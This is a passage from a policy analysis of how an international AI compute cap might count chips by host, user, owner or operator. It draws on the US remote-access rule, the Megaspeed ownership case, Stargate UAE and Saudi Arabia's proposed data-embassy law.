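At 4 × 10^14 operations per second each, 758 H100s together perform about 3 × 10^17 per second. They would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling for any training run, 10^24 FLOP, in 38 days. They could repeat the training of DeepSeek-V3 in just under four months and reach 10^25 FLOP in a little over a year. An amount of compute that the American rule treats as insignificant is therefore enough to break the strictest proposed cap nine times a year. But the two limits serve different purposes. The bureau wants to keep Chinese companies from the very large clusters that leading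 models need, and for that purpose 758 H100s is a low threshold.

### How host countries and industry have responded

Malaysia has given the fullest response so far, and it has been mixed. The trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, said on 18 November that data centre operators should comply. *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, investigates alleged re-exports* (The Star, 2026) reports that on the same day he also asked Washington to clarify the licensing requirements and the position of data centres that serve third parties. The position of those data centres is central to the new rule. When the United States blacklisted the Singapore chip buyer Megaspeed and six related companies on 24 November, the Malaysian ministry had operators told not to host them or lease them space.

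By 1 December Johari was complaining that Malaysia could not do what the United States wanted. The country lacks complete records of who buys Nvidia's chips, and the minister asked parliament how Washington expected enforcement "if we don't even know who are importing these chips". The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026) reports that, after four years of US controls, the government has asked the United States for the list of buyers. A host basis in a treaty would depend on these records, and a member government would have to build a register of chips before it could report a national total.

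On the same day, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia would accept an American condition that chips made in the country by American companies go only to the United States. It would not accept conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026) reports that Anwar had already told President Trump this in Manila. The condition concerns making chips rather than renting compute, but the principle that the United States may bind only its own companies in Malaysia would apply to both.

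Malaysia's investment figures help to explain this position. Mustaffa reports that data centres and cloud computing accounted for RM123.5 billion, or 35.2 per cent, of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. Across all sectors, the United States was the largest foreign investor, with about RM60 billion, followed by China and Singapore with around RM38 billion each. Malaysia therefore stands to lose by offending either the United States or China.

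The effect on business is harder to judge after three weeks. Heim and colleagues had asked in 2024 how readily compute customers move when rules change. Samuel Tan, who runs a Malaysian property consultancy, said that investors had become more selective but had not left, and that projects with mainly Chinese customers could have trouble raising money. The Shanghai source thought that up to half of the capacity already under contract in Southeast Asia "may not happen". That is one person's guess, and some of the capacity may have been speculative, but it suggests that a large share of planned building can depend on one legal reading of "export". Industry sources also told Mustaffa that some Malaysian data centres would be less exposed than others, since some serve social media and online shopping.

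Companies mostly want to know what the rule means. The Star's *Clearer US chip rules sought* (2026) reports a call for guidance and support with the licensing requirements. Morrison Foerster objects to the rule's "contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data centres that served Chinese companies remotely, a sensitive matter for anyone who had relied on the 2009 opinion. It also suggests that companies use the comment period, open until 19 January 2027, to question the threshold and the method of adding up sites. The drafting has caused unease too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote the rule and directed its release. A fellow of the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, told Stan that none of the bureau's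 earlier rules had come from outside it.

### The gaps that remain

A developer can still divide its work among sites that are not linked. Morrison Foerster advise operators with several sites to consider whether the bureau would add them together, and whether to keep compute for Chinese customers separate. Heim and colleagues doubted that dividing a run among providers would work, but they assumed a threshold just above the largest current models, and many providers have 700 H100s to rent. A run on 100,000 H100s would need more than 130 such providers, and linking their sites might bring them back under the rule, so developers probably can't train leading models this way. They can still train smaller models, run experiments and run finished models, because separate jobs don't need linked sites.

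Rules based on the user also depend on what the supplier knows. Under US export law, being aware that something is highly likely counts as knowing it, so a supplier cannot protect itself simply by not asking. But a customer with a local company, local directors and an obscure parent may pass an honest check. Rules based on the user share this weakness with rules based on the owner, because both require someone to trace a company to its ultimate parent, and the Megaspeed case shows how difficult that can be.

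The exemption for recommender systems creates a different problem, because the same chips can also train language models. ByteDance, the developer of TikTok, needs large amounts of compute for both. If it switched exempt chips to training, the change would require a licence, but the operator would first have to notice it, and neither the contract nor the building would look any different. The MIRI draft addresses this by having inspectors rerun declared work, but the American government has no inspectors permanently stationed in Malaysian data centres.

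Chips already abroad are also hard to control. The United States cannot switch them off or collect them, so its main threat against an operator who carries on without a licence is to cut off future supplies. That threat is serious for a company that wants to expand, but weaker if the company already has enough chips for the next few years. The United States has even less control over chips from Chinese manufacturers, and Anwar's position does not rule them out.

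One gap is in the United States itself. The rule's licence requirement applies to exports, re-exports and transfers within foreign countries, and its summary refers to "overseas data centers". An American company that installs chips in Virginia exports nothing, so a Chinese developer can apparently still rent them, as Egan and Heim pointed out in 2023. The American government may not mind much, because it can see and regulate a data centre on its own territory. Under a compute cap, however, the same exception would make the United States the largest haven, because it has the most compute.

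### Why an agreed cap would work differently

The American controls limit what one group of companies can get and leave the United States free to train whatever it likes, whereas a cap would also bind the countries that wrote it. Malaysia now gives up Chinese customers to protect another country's lead, and in return it keeps its access to American chips and investment. A host country that joined a compute agreement would give up the same business for a limit that also applied to American companies. It is uncertain whether this would make Anwar's successors more willing, but they could no longer object that the rule serves a single country.

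A government can make or change a unilateral rule quickly. The Diffusion Rule lasted four months before the next administration abandoned it, and the US loosened its restriction on direct sales to China in the same year that it tightened its restriction on renting. A developer who dislikes the rules, or a country that profits from a gap in them, can reasonably wait. Treaty limits would take much longer to agree, but notice periods and the need for other parties' consent would make them harder to drop.

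The American approach has an advantage for dealing with non-parties because it has never needed their consent. Its leverage comes from supplying chips that the operators of every large data centre outside China want, so it applies to a site in Malaysia whether or not Malaysia has signed anything. A coalition that included the United States could attach the same conditions to every chip it sold, barring use above the cap by any customer at any later date. The provisions on linked sites and changes of use could go into such a contract or licence almost unchanged.

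The greatest difference is who would help with enforcement. China now has no reason to tell Washington which Chinese companies rent chips in Johor, so American officials have to work it out from ownership records and the questions suppliers ask their customers. If China were a party to a cap, its government would have a duty to find out, and it has more power over a company in Shanghai than Malaysia or the United States does.

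## Megaspeed and the 50 percent rule: when the owner of the chips is unclear

The ownership test that the United States added in November 2023 works only if someone can identify a chip buyer's ultimate parent. Megaspeed International, a cloud company in Singapore, became the largest buyer of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia while the test was in force, and outsiders still can't say for certain who controlled it. Megaspeed needed a licence for chips it installed in the region if a Chinese company controlled it, but not if its entries in the company register are complete.

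### Declared owners and suspected ones

Megaspeed began in September 2015 as 7Road International, according to Liang's *Megaspeed on US blacklist* (2026). It was the Singapore subsidiary of 7Road, a Chinese gaming company with state investors, according to Tom's Hardware. In March 2023, five months after the first American chip controls, it took its present name and Huang Le Limited became its owner. Thairath Online describes Huang Le Limited as a British Virgin Islands company controlled by Megaspeed's founder, Huang Le, also known as Alice Huang. That November, Huang Le Limited sold Megaspeed to Swiftdata, a newly formed Singapore company. Singapore's register lists Tan Yong Pong, a Singaporean, as the sole director of both Megaspeed and Swiftdata, and Thairath Online identifies Tan as Swiftdata's owner.

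The American ownership test also took effect in November 2023. No published evidence connects the two events, and Huang Le Limited might have passed the test too, since the British Virgin Islands are not under an American arms embargo.

The register is less useful for identifying who ran the company. Huang was a director only from March to November 2023, but Tom's Hardware describes her as leading Megaspeed in 2024, American and Singaporean officials interviewed her in June 2025, and the company says she left on 30 August 2025. Megaspeed did not answer when The Straits Times asked what her role had been before she left. Many senior managers are not directors, so this does not prove anything improper, but a test based on shareholders and directors would have missed her after November 2023.

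Even the parent company's office is hard to find. Swiftdata changed its registered address in April 2026, and a reporter who visited the new address in November found an interior design firm there (Liang, 2026, *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*).

Megaspeed is suspected of keeping its Chinese connections after the sales of 2023. Nvidia denied in 2025 that Megaspeed had ties to China. The American blacklisting of November 2026 includes Swiftdata but does not name anyone above it, whether 7Road's Chinese parent or any individual.

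### What it bought and where the chips went

Customs data from Malaysia and Indonesia show that Megaspeed imported about 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. More than half were Blackwell chips. Even if each chip were only as powerful as an H100, the total would be about 180 times the threshold in the November 2026 rule on remote access. If the chips were in a single cluster, they would reach the MIRI draft's limit of 10^24 FLOP in about five hours.

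Internal records that Reuters reviewed show a much larger figure. AsiaOne's *Megaspeed records reveal $16.7b in Nvidia deals with Alibaba unit, Inspur-linked supplier* (2026) puts it at US$13.3 billion in contracts for Nvidia hardware under American export controls. The Straits Times' *Megaspeed’s US$13b in AI computing deals* (2026) reports that the total also includes deposits, loans and linked transactions from 2024 and 2025. The records include about $300 million of cloud agreements between the group's own Singapore and Malaysian subsidiaries. The customs figure is therefore a better guide to what arrived.

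Many of the chips went to Malaysia. Megaspeed's Malaysian arm, Speedmatrix, reportedly received more than 200 shipments of restricted technology between June 2024 and June 2025 (Chuah, 2026, *No Malaysian probe yet into Nvidia customer Megaspeed’s unit*). Malaysia's trade ministry says that Speedmatrix imports its own servers and runs them in rented data centres (Tan, 2026, *Malaysia denies clearing Megaspeed, checks for illegal chip re-exports*).

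The central question in the smuggling allegations is whether all the chips stayed in Malaysia. Malaysia requires no licence to import AI chips, and it did not require permits for American ones to leave the country until July 2025, after those shipments had arrived (Teoh, *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling*, 2026). Throughout the year the shipments arrived, a server could have left without such a permit.

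### Alibaba as customer and lender

The best-documented user is Alibaba. Its Singapore subsidiary, Apex Enterprise Solutions, signed a service agreement with Megaspeed in January 2024, and a person close to Alibaba told Bloomberg that this let Alibaba rent computing power. On 18 June 2024 Apex paid up to nearly $474 million in advance, and Megaspeed offered shares in Speedmatrix as collateral. Megaspeed's imports of Nvidia chips began within a week. *US blacklists Alibaba’s Singapore unit Apex over its Megaspeed ties* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites corporate and customs records for these details. Records that Reuters saw also show billions of dollars in refundable deposits from Apex and agreements for computing capacity through 2028.

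The same person close to Alibaba described the payment as an ordinary deposit. Small cloud companies commonly wait for a guaranteed customer before they buy chips. Renting chips in Malaysia to a Chinese company was also generally legal until the November 2026 rule, so the best-documented part of the story may have broken no American law. The New York Times traced how Megaspeed ran chips for Alibaba and reported that Alibaba had co-founded a laboratory with links to China's military. Alibaba called this "groundless" (Stanciuc, 2026, *Alibaba, Megaspeed’s backer, co-founded a military-linked AI lab*).

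A compute agreement could attribute these chips by host, user or owner, with very different results. A host basis would count them toward the totals of Malaysia, Indonesia and any other country where they are located. A user basis would count the share that Alibaba rents toward China's total. An owner basis would count the 136,000 chips toward Singapore's total, based on the register, or toward China's if someone proved the disputed claim that 7Road or another Chinese company was the ultimate parent.

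### Where the investigations stand

The United States has been investigating Megaspeed since 2024. US officials and local police carried out an inspection in Singapore in June 2025, according to CNA's *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Nvidia stopped selling to the company the same month. Evertiq's *US confirms criminal export control investigation into Megaspeed* (2026) reports that the Justice Department now leads a criminal investigation into possible export violations.

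On 23 November 2026, the Commerce Department put Megaspeed, Swiftdata, Apex and four subsidiaries on its Entity List, which means sellers need a licence to supply them and will probably not get one. The department cited a "significant risk" of the companies "being or becoming involved" in diversion. Bot Mutiny's *Megaspeed Added to U.S. Entity List by Commerce* (2026) points out that the department does not say in the rule that any diversion took place.

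Singapore questioned Huang and released her. Prime Minister Lawrence Wong said there was no basis for prosecution, although Singapore is still examining whether Megaspeed broke its laws (AsiaOne, *Singapore investigating Nvidia-linked Megaspeed after US blacklisting*, 2026). Its authorities have also complained of "limited information or assistance" from their American counterparts in the 2025 investigation. Malaysia's trade minister said on 10 November that there was no credible evidence against Speedmatrix. Three days later the ministry said it had not cleared the company and was checking with customs whether any chips had left Malaysia.

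Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. It says it cooperated with the US inspections, and it has hired a US law firm to carry out a "comprehensive census" of its chips and check its compliance (CNA, *Nvidia customer Megaspeed says it cooperated with US inspections*, 2026). Alibaba says Apex "never diverted" restricted chips, and will contest the listing. If investigators accept the census, it could settle whether the chips are still where Megaspeed says they are, but it won't show who controls the company.

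### The Affiliates Rule and its suspension

The Entity List traditionally restricts only the companies it names. A listed company could therefore set up a subsidiary under a new name and keep buying until American officials found it. The Affiliates Rule of 30 September 2025 closed this gap by automatically extending the restrictions to any company in which listed firms hold at least 50 percent. Direct and indirect holdings both count, and the shares of several listed owners are added together, according to the Federal Register notice of the rule's suspension. Sellers would have to work out for themselves which customers this covered.

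The rule lasted about six weeks before the Commerce Department suspended it on 10 November 2025. It was due to return automatically on 10 November 2026, but days before that date, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) extended the suspension to 10 January 2027. As of early December 2026, the rule is not in force.

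DIGITIMES's *US-China trade truce gains breathing room* (2026) ties the delay to the trade truce. China extended its own suspension of export controls on 16 American entities for two months from 10 November, citing the latest round of trade talks (Xinhua, *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities*, 2026). The ownership test has become a concession to trade in a wider negotiation. A compute agreement would need to put its ownership test in the treaty text, so that no party could suspend it alone.

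The Affiliates Rule would probably not have stopped Megaspeed's purchases in 2024, because none of its declared owners was on the Entity List then. The listing of Apex may be the first against any Alibaba unit. The rule's suspension matters more now that Megaspeed itself is listed. Megaspeed's 2024 accounts show seven subsidiaries in five overseas markets (Cheong and Liang, 2026, *Alibaba-Megaspeed financing link traced via Singapore, Malaysia units amid Nvidia chip scrutiny*). The Commerce Department listed four subsidiaries, in Malaysia and Thailand. If the others still exist and Megaspeed still owns at least half of each, the Affiliates Rule would restrict them automatically. Without it, the department has to add them one by one.

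### Three ownership tests and how to get around them

Suppose that a compute agreement charges chips by owner, and that two AI developers, Alder and Birch, come from member countries that have reached their caps. They want another 10,000 H100s without adding to either country's total. A company called Quay, in a country outside the agreement, will own the chips. Its shares could be arranged in several ways:

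- **A chain.** Alder owns 60 percent of a holding company, which owns 60 percent of Quay. Unrelated local investors hold the rest.
- **A joint venture.** Alder and Birch own 49 percent of Quay each, and its manager owns the last 2 percent.
- **A contract.** The manager owns all of Quay. Alder pays for the chips in advance, takes Quay's shares as security, reserves all the capacity for five years and can veto other customers.

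A percentage test checks whether any single restricted owner holds at least 50 percent of the company. An aggregation test adds the restricted owners' holdings together. A control test identifies who can actually direct the company, for example by choosing its board or deciding what its chips are used for.

| Arrangement | Percentage test | Aggregation test | Control test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chain | Depends on how it counts indirect holdings | Same problem | Catches it |
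| Joint venture | Misses it (49 percent each) | Catches it (98 percent) | Catches it if Alder and Birch act together |
| Contract | Misses it (no shares) | Misses it (no shares) | Catches it if the assessor sees the contract |

A treaty would have to specify how to count ownership through a chain of companies. Multiplying the two holdings gives Alder 36 percent of Quay, which is below the 50 percent threshold. The Affiliates Rule instead applies the threshold to each company in turn. Because Alder owns more than half of the holding company, the holding company is itself restricted, and its 60 percent of Quay counts in full.

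But the stepwise method isn't always stricter. If Alder owned 49 percent of a holding company that owned 90 percent of Quay, and held the other 10 percent of Quay directly, multiplication would give Alder 54.1 percent of Quay. The stepwise method would count only the 10 percent, because Alder's stake in the holding company is below 50 percent. A careful agreement would apply both methods and use the higher result.

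Lowering the threshold makes evasion harder but doesn't end it. If restricted owners' stakes aren't added together, a 50 percent threshold lets two of them hold 49 percent each, or 98 percent of the company. A 25 percent threshold lets three hold 24 percent each, or 72 percent. At 10 percent, a majority takes six owners with 9 percent each. Each extra owner is another company that has to cooperate and keep quiet. Adding the stakes together prevents this, but only if the assessor knows that all the owners are restricted. If one of them has a local resident hold its shares as a nominee, the assessor's total will be too low.

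A cap on national totals could do without the threshold by dividing the chips in proportion to the shares. Alder's and Birch's countries would each be assigned 4,900 of the joint venture's chips, so neither developer would gain anything by stopping at 49 percent. This method would not address the contract, and it would not work for a cap on a cluster or a training run, since Quay's 10,000 chips can train the same model however the shares are divided.

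Of the three tests, only a control test catches the contract, but applying it requires judgement. Banks often take shares as security, and large customers often reserve capacity years ahead, without either running the business. The arrangement between Apex and Megaspeed had some of these features, and the published facts are consistent with an ordinary customer protecting its deposit. An assessor would need to know whether Apex could choose what ran on the chips, refuse other customers or remove the management. Without the full contracts, a strict control test would treat many lenders as owners, and a lenient one would miss Alder.

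### What an owner basis would need

Singapore's company register named a shareholder and a director for Megaspeed, and no one has shown that those entries were wrong. A compute agreement would need to start with a register of chips, linking each large batch to its legal owner, the beneficial owners behind it and anyone with a contractual veto. This register would have to record changes promptly, because Megaspeed changed hands twice in one year.

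Buyers could be required to disclose financial ties that a share register does not show, including their sources of funds, large advance payments, pledges of their shares and any customer with a claim to, say, a quarter of their capacity. The most useful question about Megaspeed might have been where its money came from, since a company with a new name and a single declared owner was ordering billions of dollars' worth of hardware. These disclosures would have revealed Apex's deposit and collateral before the first server arrived. Malaysian law does not even require data centres to reveal their end users, although people in the industry estimate that about half of the country's 1.4 gigawatts of capacity serves the Chinese market.

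Chip sellers are well placed to check the answers before they deliver. Nvidia already asks its cloud partners for some information about their customers and limits Chinese business to 49 percent of the services they offer. Megaspeed, which describes itself as one of these partners, still became the region's largest buyer, and Nvidia cut it off only in the month of the official inspection. Whether Megaspeed stayed within the limit isn't public. A company that earns billions from a customer shouldn't be the only one vetting that customer, so an agreement would need outside auditors who could see both the seller's files and the buyer's contracts.

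Governments would also have to share what they find. Singapore and the United States are on good terms and inspected Megaspeed together, yet Singapore complained that it received little help. To trace an ownership chain through four or five countries, investigators would need those governments to be under a firm duty to answer requests by set deadlines.

Finally, an agreement needs a rule for chips whose owner nobody can identify. If those chips count toward no country's total, evaders will hide who owns theirs. The parties could refuse new chips to any buyer whose ultimate owner they can't establish, and count chips already delivered toward the total of the country where they are located. A member government would then have good reason to find out who owns the servers on its territory.

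### When the records are in a country outside the agreement

All of this becomes harder if one company in the ownership chain is in a non-party with a secrecy law. Members can open their own registers, but these would show only the name of a foreign company. The local agent or bank that knows the owner may break the law by telling a foreign government, and the non-party has no treaty duty to change that law. A member's own territories could pose a similar problem. Britain usually decides separately whether to extend a treaty to places such as the British Virgin Islands, so British membership alone might not open the records of a company like Huang Le Limited.

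One secret link in the ownership chain is enough to defeat any of the tests, because outsiders can't calculate the ownership shares above it or see who gives the orders. A seller can still insist on a full list of owners before shipping, since the buyer can usually provide one. But neither the seller nor a member government can check that list against the non-party's records. Researchers posing as clients have also found agents willing to set up companies without asking who is behind them.

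The safest response is to treat chips as owned by a restricted company when nobody can verify the ownership chain. This would also shut out some honest investors, since ordinary investment funds use the same jurisdictions for tax and legal reasons. Those funds could restructure if they wanted chips badly enough. But once chips are in a non-party country, their owner can sell the company that holds them without moving any servers. If the country's law keeps the sale secret, no member will know that the chips should be counted in a different account.

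## Gulf data centres under foreign law: when control is split between countries

In the Megaspeed case, it was hard to find out who owned the chips. At the largest data centres in the Gulf, the companies are well known and have announced their roles. But it is still unclear which country should be responsible for the computing, because companies from at least two countries each control part of the same site.

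### Who controls what at Stargate UAE

A data centre's landlord owns the building and supplies its power and cooling. Other companies may own the chips, operate the machines and rent the computing power as tenants. The host state has authority over everything on its territory. Each of these parties can argue that another is responsible for a training run.

Emirati and American companies split control of Stargate UAE, a one-gigawatt cluster under construction in Abu Dhabi. G42, the AI company that leads the project, is controlled by the Emirati national security adviser, Sheikh Tahnoun bin Zayed al Nahyan. Its subsidiary Khazna is developing the site, according to Semafor's *Massive Stargate UAE data center takes shape* (2025). The official announcement names OpenAI and the American cloud company Oracle as operators (mohamedbinzayed.ae's *Global tech alliance launches Stargate UAE*, 2025).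 The research group Epoch AI thinks G42 probably owns the chips and lists OpenAI as their user (*OpenAI Stargate UAE*).

| Party | At Stargate UAE | What it controls | How it could pass on responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host state | United Arab Emirates | Land, permits, police | American companies run the machines |
| Landlord | Khazna, part of G42 | Building, power, cooling | It sells space and electricity, whatever the tenant does with them |
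| Chip owner | Probably G42 | The hardware | The operator decides who can log in |
| Operator | OpenAI and Oracle | Access, scheduling, maintenance | The tenant chooses the work |
| Tenant | OpenAI | The training itself | The host country's law allows it |

The last column is hypothetical, since no cap applies to the site. If the United States had joined a cap and the Emirates had not, the attribution basis would determine whether the agreement covered the cluster. On a host basis, the whole cluster would count as the Emirates' compute and fall outside the agreement. The same would be true on an owner basis if G42 does own the chips. On an operator or user basis, all of it would count towards the United States' cap.

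Epoch AI projects about 253,000 H100-equivalents for the first 200 megawatts and around two million for the full gigawatt, which it expects in early 2028. If each H100-equivalent performs 4 × 10^14 operations per second, the first phase would reach the MIRI draft's ceiling of 10^24 FLOP in under three hours, and the full cluster in about 21 minutes.

In November 2026 Epoch AI still put the site's working capacity at zero. Khazna has since finished the two buildings for the first 200 megawatts and is starting to commission them, according to Telecompaper's *G42 reaches key construction milestones at UAE-US AI campus*.

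The plans for the rest of the campus are less settled. Stargate UAE is the first part of a five-gigawatt project that G42 originally meant to build on a single 26-square-kilometre site. Iranian attacks damaged two Amazon data centres in the Emirates in March 2026, and in April Iran's armed forces named Stargate UAE as a possible target. The Straits Times' *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026) reports that the later phases will probably become a network of data centres across the country, some perhaps underground. G42 says work is going as planned. If the campus is split up, a cap on clusters would need to define a cluster so that linked sites are counted together, and those sites could have different landlords and operators.

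The war also affects how attractive the Emirates would be as a haven. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Compute Coalition*, estimated that before the war a large data centre there took about 22 months from approval to running chips, slightly less than in the United States. In their financial model, a year's delay costs a 100-megawatt American data centre more than $500 million. A delay of a year and a half would drop the Emirates to fourth among the ten countries they compared. Developers looking for a haven would presumably weigh the same risks, so lax rules alone may not attract them.

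### What the American licences require

The United States kept some control over these campuses by regulating chip exports. The Trump administration dropped the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, but older rules still required American approval for all chip sales to the Emirates and Saudi Arabia, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*. Egan (2025) reports in *Global Compute and National Security* that the agreement announced that month would have let the Emirates import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year.

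The approvals came more slowly, and American companies got them first. In September 2025 the Commerce Department licensed Microsoft to ship more than 60,000 chips to the Emirates under what Microsoft called "stringent" safeguards (Fortune, *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE*, 2025). Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* reports that a further round of approvals covered only American companies such as Oracle, while G42 was still negotiating.

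In its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* that November, the US Commerce Department allowed G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips each. At roughly two kilowatts per chip, Stargate UAE's one gigawatt could power about 500,000 of them, so G42's allowance would fill only about 7 percent of the site. To fill the rest, G42 would need more licences, or an American company would have to own the chips. If Oracle bought them, counting chips by owner would attribute them to the United States instead of the Emirates, although they would run in the same building for the same tenant.

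Both companies have to meet "rigorous security and reporting requirements", which the Commerce Department did not publish with its statement. The Middle East Institute's *US Authorizes Chips for the UAE Saudi Arabia* (2026) calls on the department to publish them. G42's own description gives some idea of them. The company governs the chips through a compliance system called the Regulated Technology Environment (AAP's *G42 Receives U.S. Approval for Advanced AI Chip Exports*). It plans to check the chips' location and track them cryptographically, so that American officials can continuously see how G42 uses them (Circuit's *G42 unveils monitoring system to safeguard U.S.-made AI chips*). The Emirates also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres.

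These measures are meant to keep the chips away from China, and none of the published ones limits how much OpenAI or anyone else may train. But much of the equipment could also be used to enforce a compute cap. For example, a system that tracks each chip's location and activity could be used to report training runs that pass 10^24 FLOP. The United States would have to require this reporting in its licences, which would be easier before the chips shipped.

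### Saudi Arabia and the data embassy

Saudi Arabia's campuses are at an earlier stage. Its sovereign wealth fund launched Humain in May 2025, and Humain's chief executive wanted American shareholders for a 6.6-gigawatt project due by 2034, according to Egan. In September 2026 Humain was seeking an initial $2.5 billion for data centres and said its plan for more than six gigawatts was on schedule despite the war (Al-Eqtisadiah's *مشروعات مراكز البيانات الخليجية تمضي قدماً رغم مخاطر الحرب* (2026)). Another Saudi company, DataVolt, mainly rents space to customers who bring their own servers. Unlike the Emirates, Saudi Arabia has made no public display of giving up Chinese technology, and Huawei remains its main supplier for 5G networks.

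The Saudi government has also considered a law that would give foreign states some legal authority over data centres on its soil. A data centre in one state that is governed by another state's law is called a data embassy. Reed Smith's *A new framework for data embassies* traces the idea to a 2017 agreement that let Estonia keep data in Luxembourg under Estonian control. In spring 2025 the Saudi communications regulator, CST (2025), asked for comments on a draft Global AI Hub Law, which would offer similar arrangements to foreign governments and businesses. A hub could be a whole data centre or a separate part of one. CMS's *Shaping the future of data sovereignty* (2025) and Pinsent Masons' *Saudi Arabia offers data sovereignty to foreign countries with ‘AI hub’ law* describe three types of hub.

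| Hub | Who runs it | Whose law applies | How the foreign state comes in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private | A foreign government, for its own use | That government's | Bilateral agreement, with immunities for staff and premises |
| Extended | A foreign operator | The foreign state's | Bilateral agreement, in which the foreign state guarantees the operator's compliance |
| Virtual | A Saudi-registered service provider, with Saudi approval | For customers' content, the law of the customer's home country | The provider designates it |

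In a virtual hub, customers' software and data would fall under the "exclusive jurisdiction" of the designated country's courts and authorities. Those bodies could order the provider to produce, disclose or preserve the content, and Saudi authorities would help enforce the orders (Bird & Bird's *KSA*). Saudi Arabia could still step in if it reasonably thought the processing might harm the kingdom "or any other state". Its Council of Ministers could end any hub arrangement to protect national security, but the hub would normally keep its legal status for another 120 days so that customers could move their data.

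Saudi Arabia has not enacted the draft, according to CMS's *AI laws and regulation in Kingdom of Saudi Arabia*. The text still shows how easily a host country could sign away powers that a compute cap depends on.

Suppose Saudi Arabia joined a cap and then hosted a private hub for a government outside the agreement. On a host basis, the chips would still count towards Saudi Arabia's cap, but the hub's immunities could prevent Saudi Arabia from admitting inspectors. Even if it moved to end the arrangement at once, the 120 days would leave time to finish a large run. On the figures used earlier, 5,000 H100s could complete two 10^25 FLOP runs in that time.

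A virtual hub could create a gap with less effort. A developer from a country outside the agreement would rent computing power there, and the provider would designate the developer's home country. That country would then have exclusive authority over the training run and no wish to stop it. It might not even know about the run, since Pinsent Masons describe bilateral agreements only for the other two types of hub. Saudi Arabia could use its right to step in, but it would first have to argue that training above the cap harms another state. One sentence in the law stating that it does could settle this in advance.

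The same provision would help the agreement if Saudi Arabia stayed outside it and the developer came from a member country. The member's authorities could then demand the records of a run inside a Saudi data centre and expect Saudi help in getting them. But the orders that Bird & Bird list concern records and data, and it is less clear that a foreign authority could order the machines to stop.

### Who operates data centres outside the United States

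Stargate UAE is one prominent case. To find out how common foreign operators are, Richardson and colleagues collected 775 existing and planned data centre projects in 123 countries, worth $360 billion in total. For each of 193 countries, they put a standard question to Perplexity, an AI search tool, and followed the links it returned. If it found nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases by hand. They reviewed every entry themselves and counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided cloud services from it.

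| Operator's home | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of investment in AI projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 18% | 48% | 56% |
| China | 8% | 5% | 0% |
| Host country, other than China | 10% | 11% | 19% |
| Other foreign countries | 12% | Negligible | 0% |
| Unknown | 53% | 36% | 25% |

The paper weights projects by investment because few have public chip counts. American companies' share of the investment is much larger than their share of the projects because they tend to run the expensive ones.

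The 48 percent is a rough figure. More than a third of the investment has no known operator, so the true American share of this sample could be anywhere from 48 to 84 percent. The sample relies on public announcements and probably misses many Chinese projects. Data collection ended in the third quarter of 2024, before Stargate UAE and Humain existed. The paper's definition of an operator is also broad for judging who controls the compute. Its starting list includes Equinix, which mostly rents space to customers with their own servers and so may be unable to see or stop what they run.

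Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is in the United States. They add 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent and find that the American government may have a legal hold on 76 percent of world capacity, or 80 percent for AI data centres. They warn that this may be too high because of the missing Chinese data.

A different calculation gives a similar American total but attributes less of it to American companies operating abroad. Phillips-Robins and colleagues estimate that almost three-quarters of advanced AI clusters were in the United States in 2025 and 14 percent were in China. If American companies ran 56 percent of the rest and nothing in China, the American total would be about 81 percent, with only six points from clusters abroad. Those clusters matter more than their share suggests, because they include the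 ones in places where a haven could arise.

### The operator as a lever

International law lets states regulate their own nationals abroad, including companies, as well as what happens on their territory. A member of a compute agreement could therefore order its operators, in every country where they work, to record who uses large amounts of computing power, report runs near the limit and cut off any customer who exceeds it. The host country would not have to join the agreement. The operator already controls the logins, so it could carry out the order without an inspector entering the country.

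This would also work on chips already in place, avoiding the main weakness of export controls. Richardson and colleagues think operators may be the second most far-reaching American tool for influencing AI abroad, after controls on chips. They expect the operator's role to grow if other countries learn to make competitive chips. But a haven full of Chinese chips would be unlikely to hire an American operator, so both tools might well fail there.

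Most countries cannot control data centres abroad through their own operators. American companies were the only operators with recorded investment in 26 countries, and Chinese companies were the only ones in eight. Operators from all other countries had almost no investment abroad. If Germany or Brazil joined a cap, it could regulate the data centres on its own soil and perhaps its own developers, but its operators would give it almost no control over data centres in countries outside the agreement. A coalition of middle powers without the United States or China would have the same problem.

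A host country that objects can also resist. Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins point out in *Compute North vs. Compute South* that laws reaching into another country are hard to enforce and that other states may contest them. Phillips-Robins and colleagues add that a country can more easily inspect and regulate a company that has sunk capital there. The host could order the operator to keep the machines running, or give the contract to a local firm. The haven would still have the chips, although replacing Oracle or Microsoft would probably reduce performance for a while and the new operator might struggle to get spare parts.

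### Gaps and overlaps

When control of a data centre is split between countries, a compute cap can apply to one training run there and not to another. Suppose the United States has joined a cap, the host country has not, and an American developer wants to train a model above the limit. The developer sets up a subsidiary in the host country and rents chips from a local owner and operator. If American law applies the cap only on American territory, neither government forbids the run, and the chip licences restrict it only if their terms cover training.

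Now suppose that an American company operates the site and that American law covers American firms' foreign subsidiaries. The United States could order the developer to stop, order the operator to cut the developer off, and refuse the owner any more chips. The host country could also intervene. Stargate UAE is much closer to this case, so for now it is better described as having overlapping control than a gap in control. That would change if an Emirati firm took over operating the site and a tenant from outside the agreement moved in.

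Several legal rules and contract terms decide which result a particular site gets.

| Rule or term | Gap | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Reach of members' laws | Their own territory only | Also their companies and the foreign subsidiaries they control |
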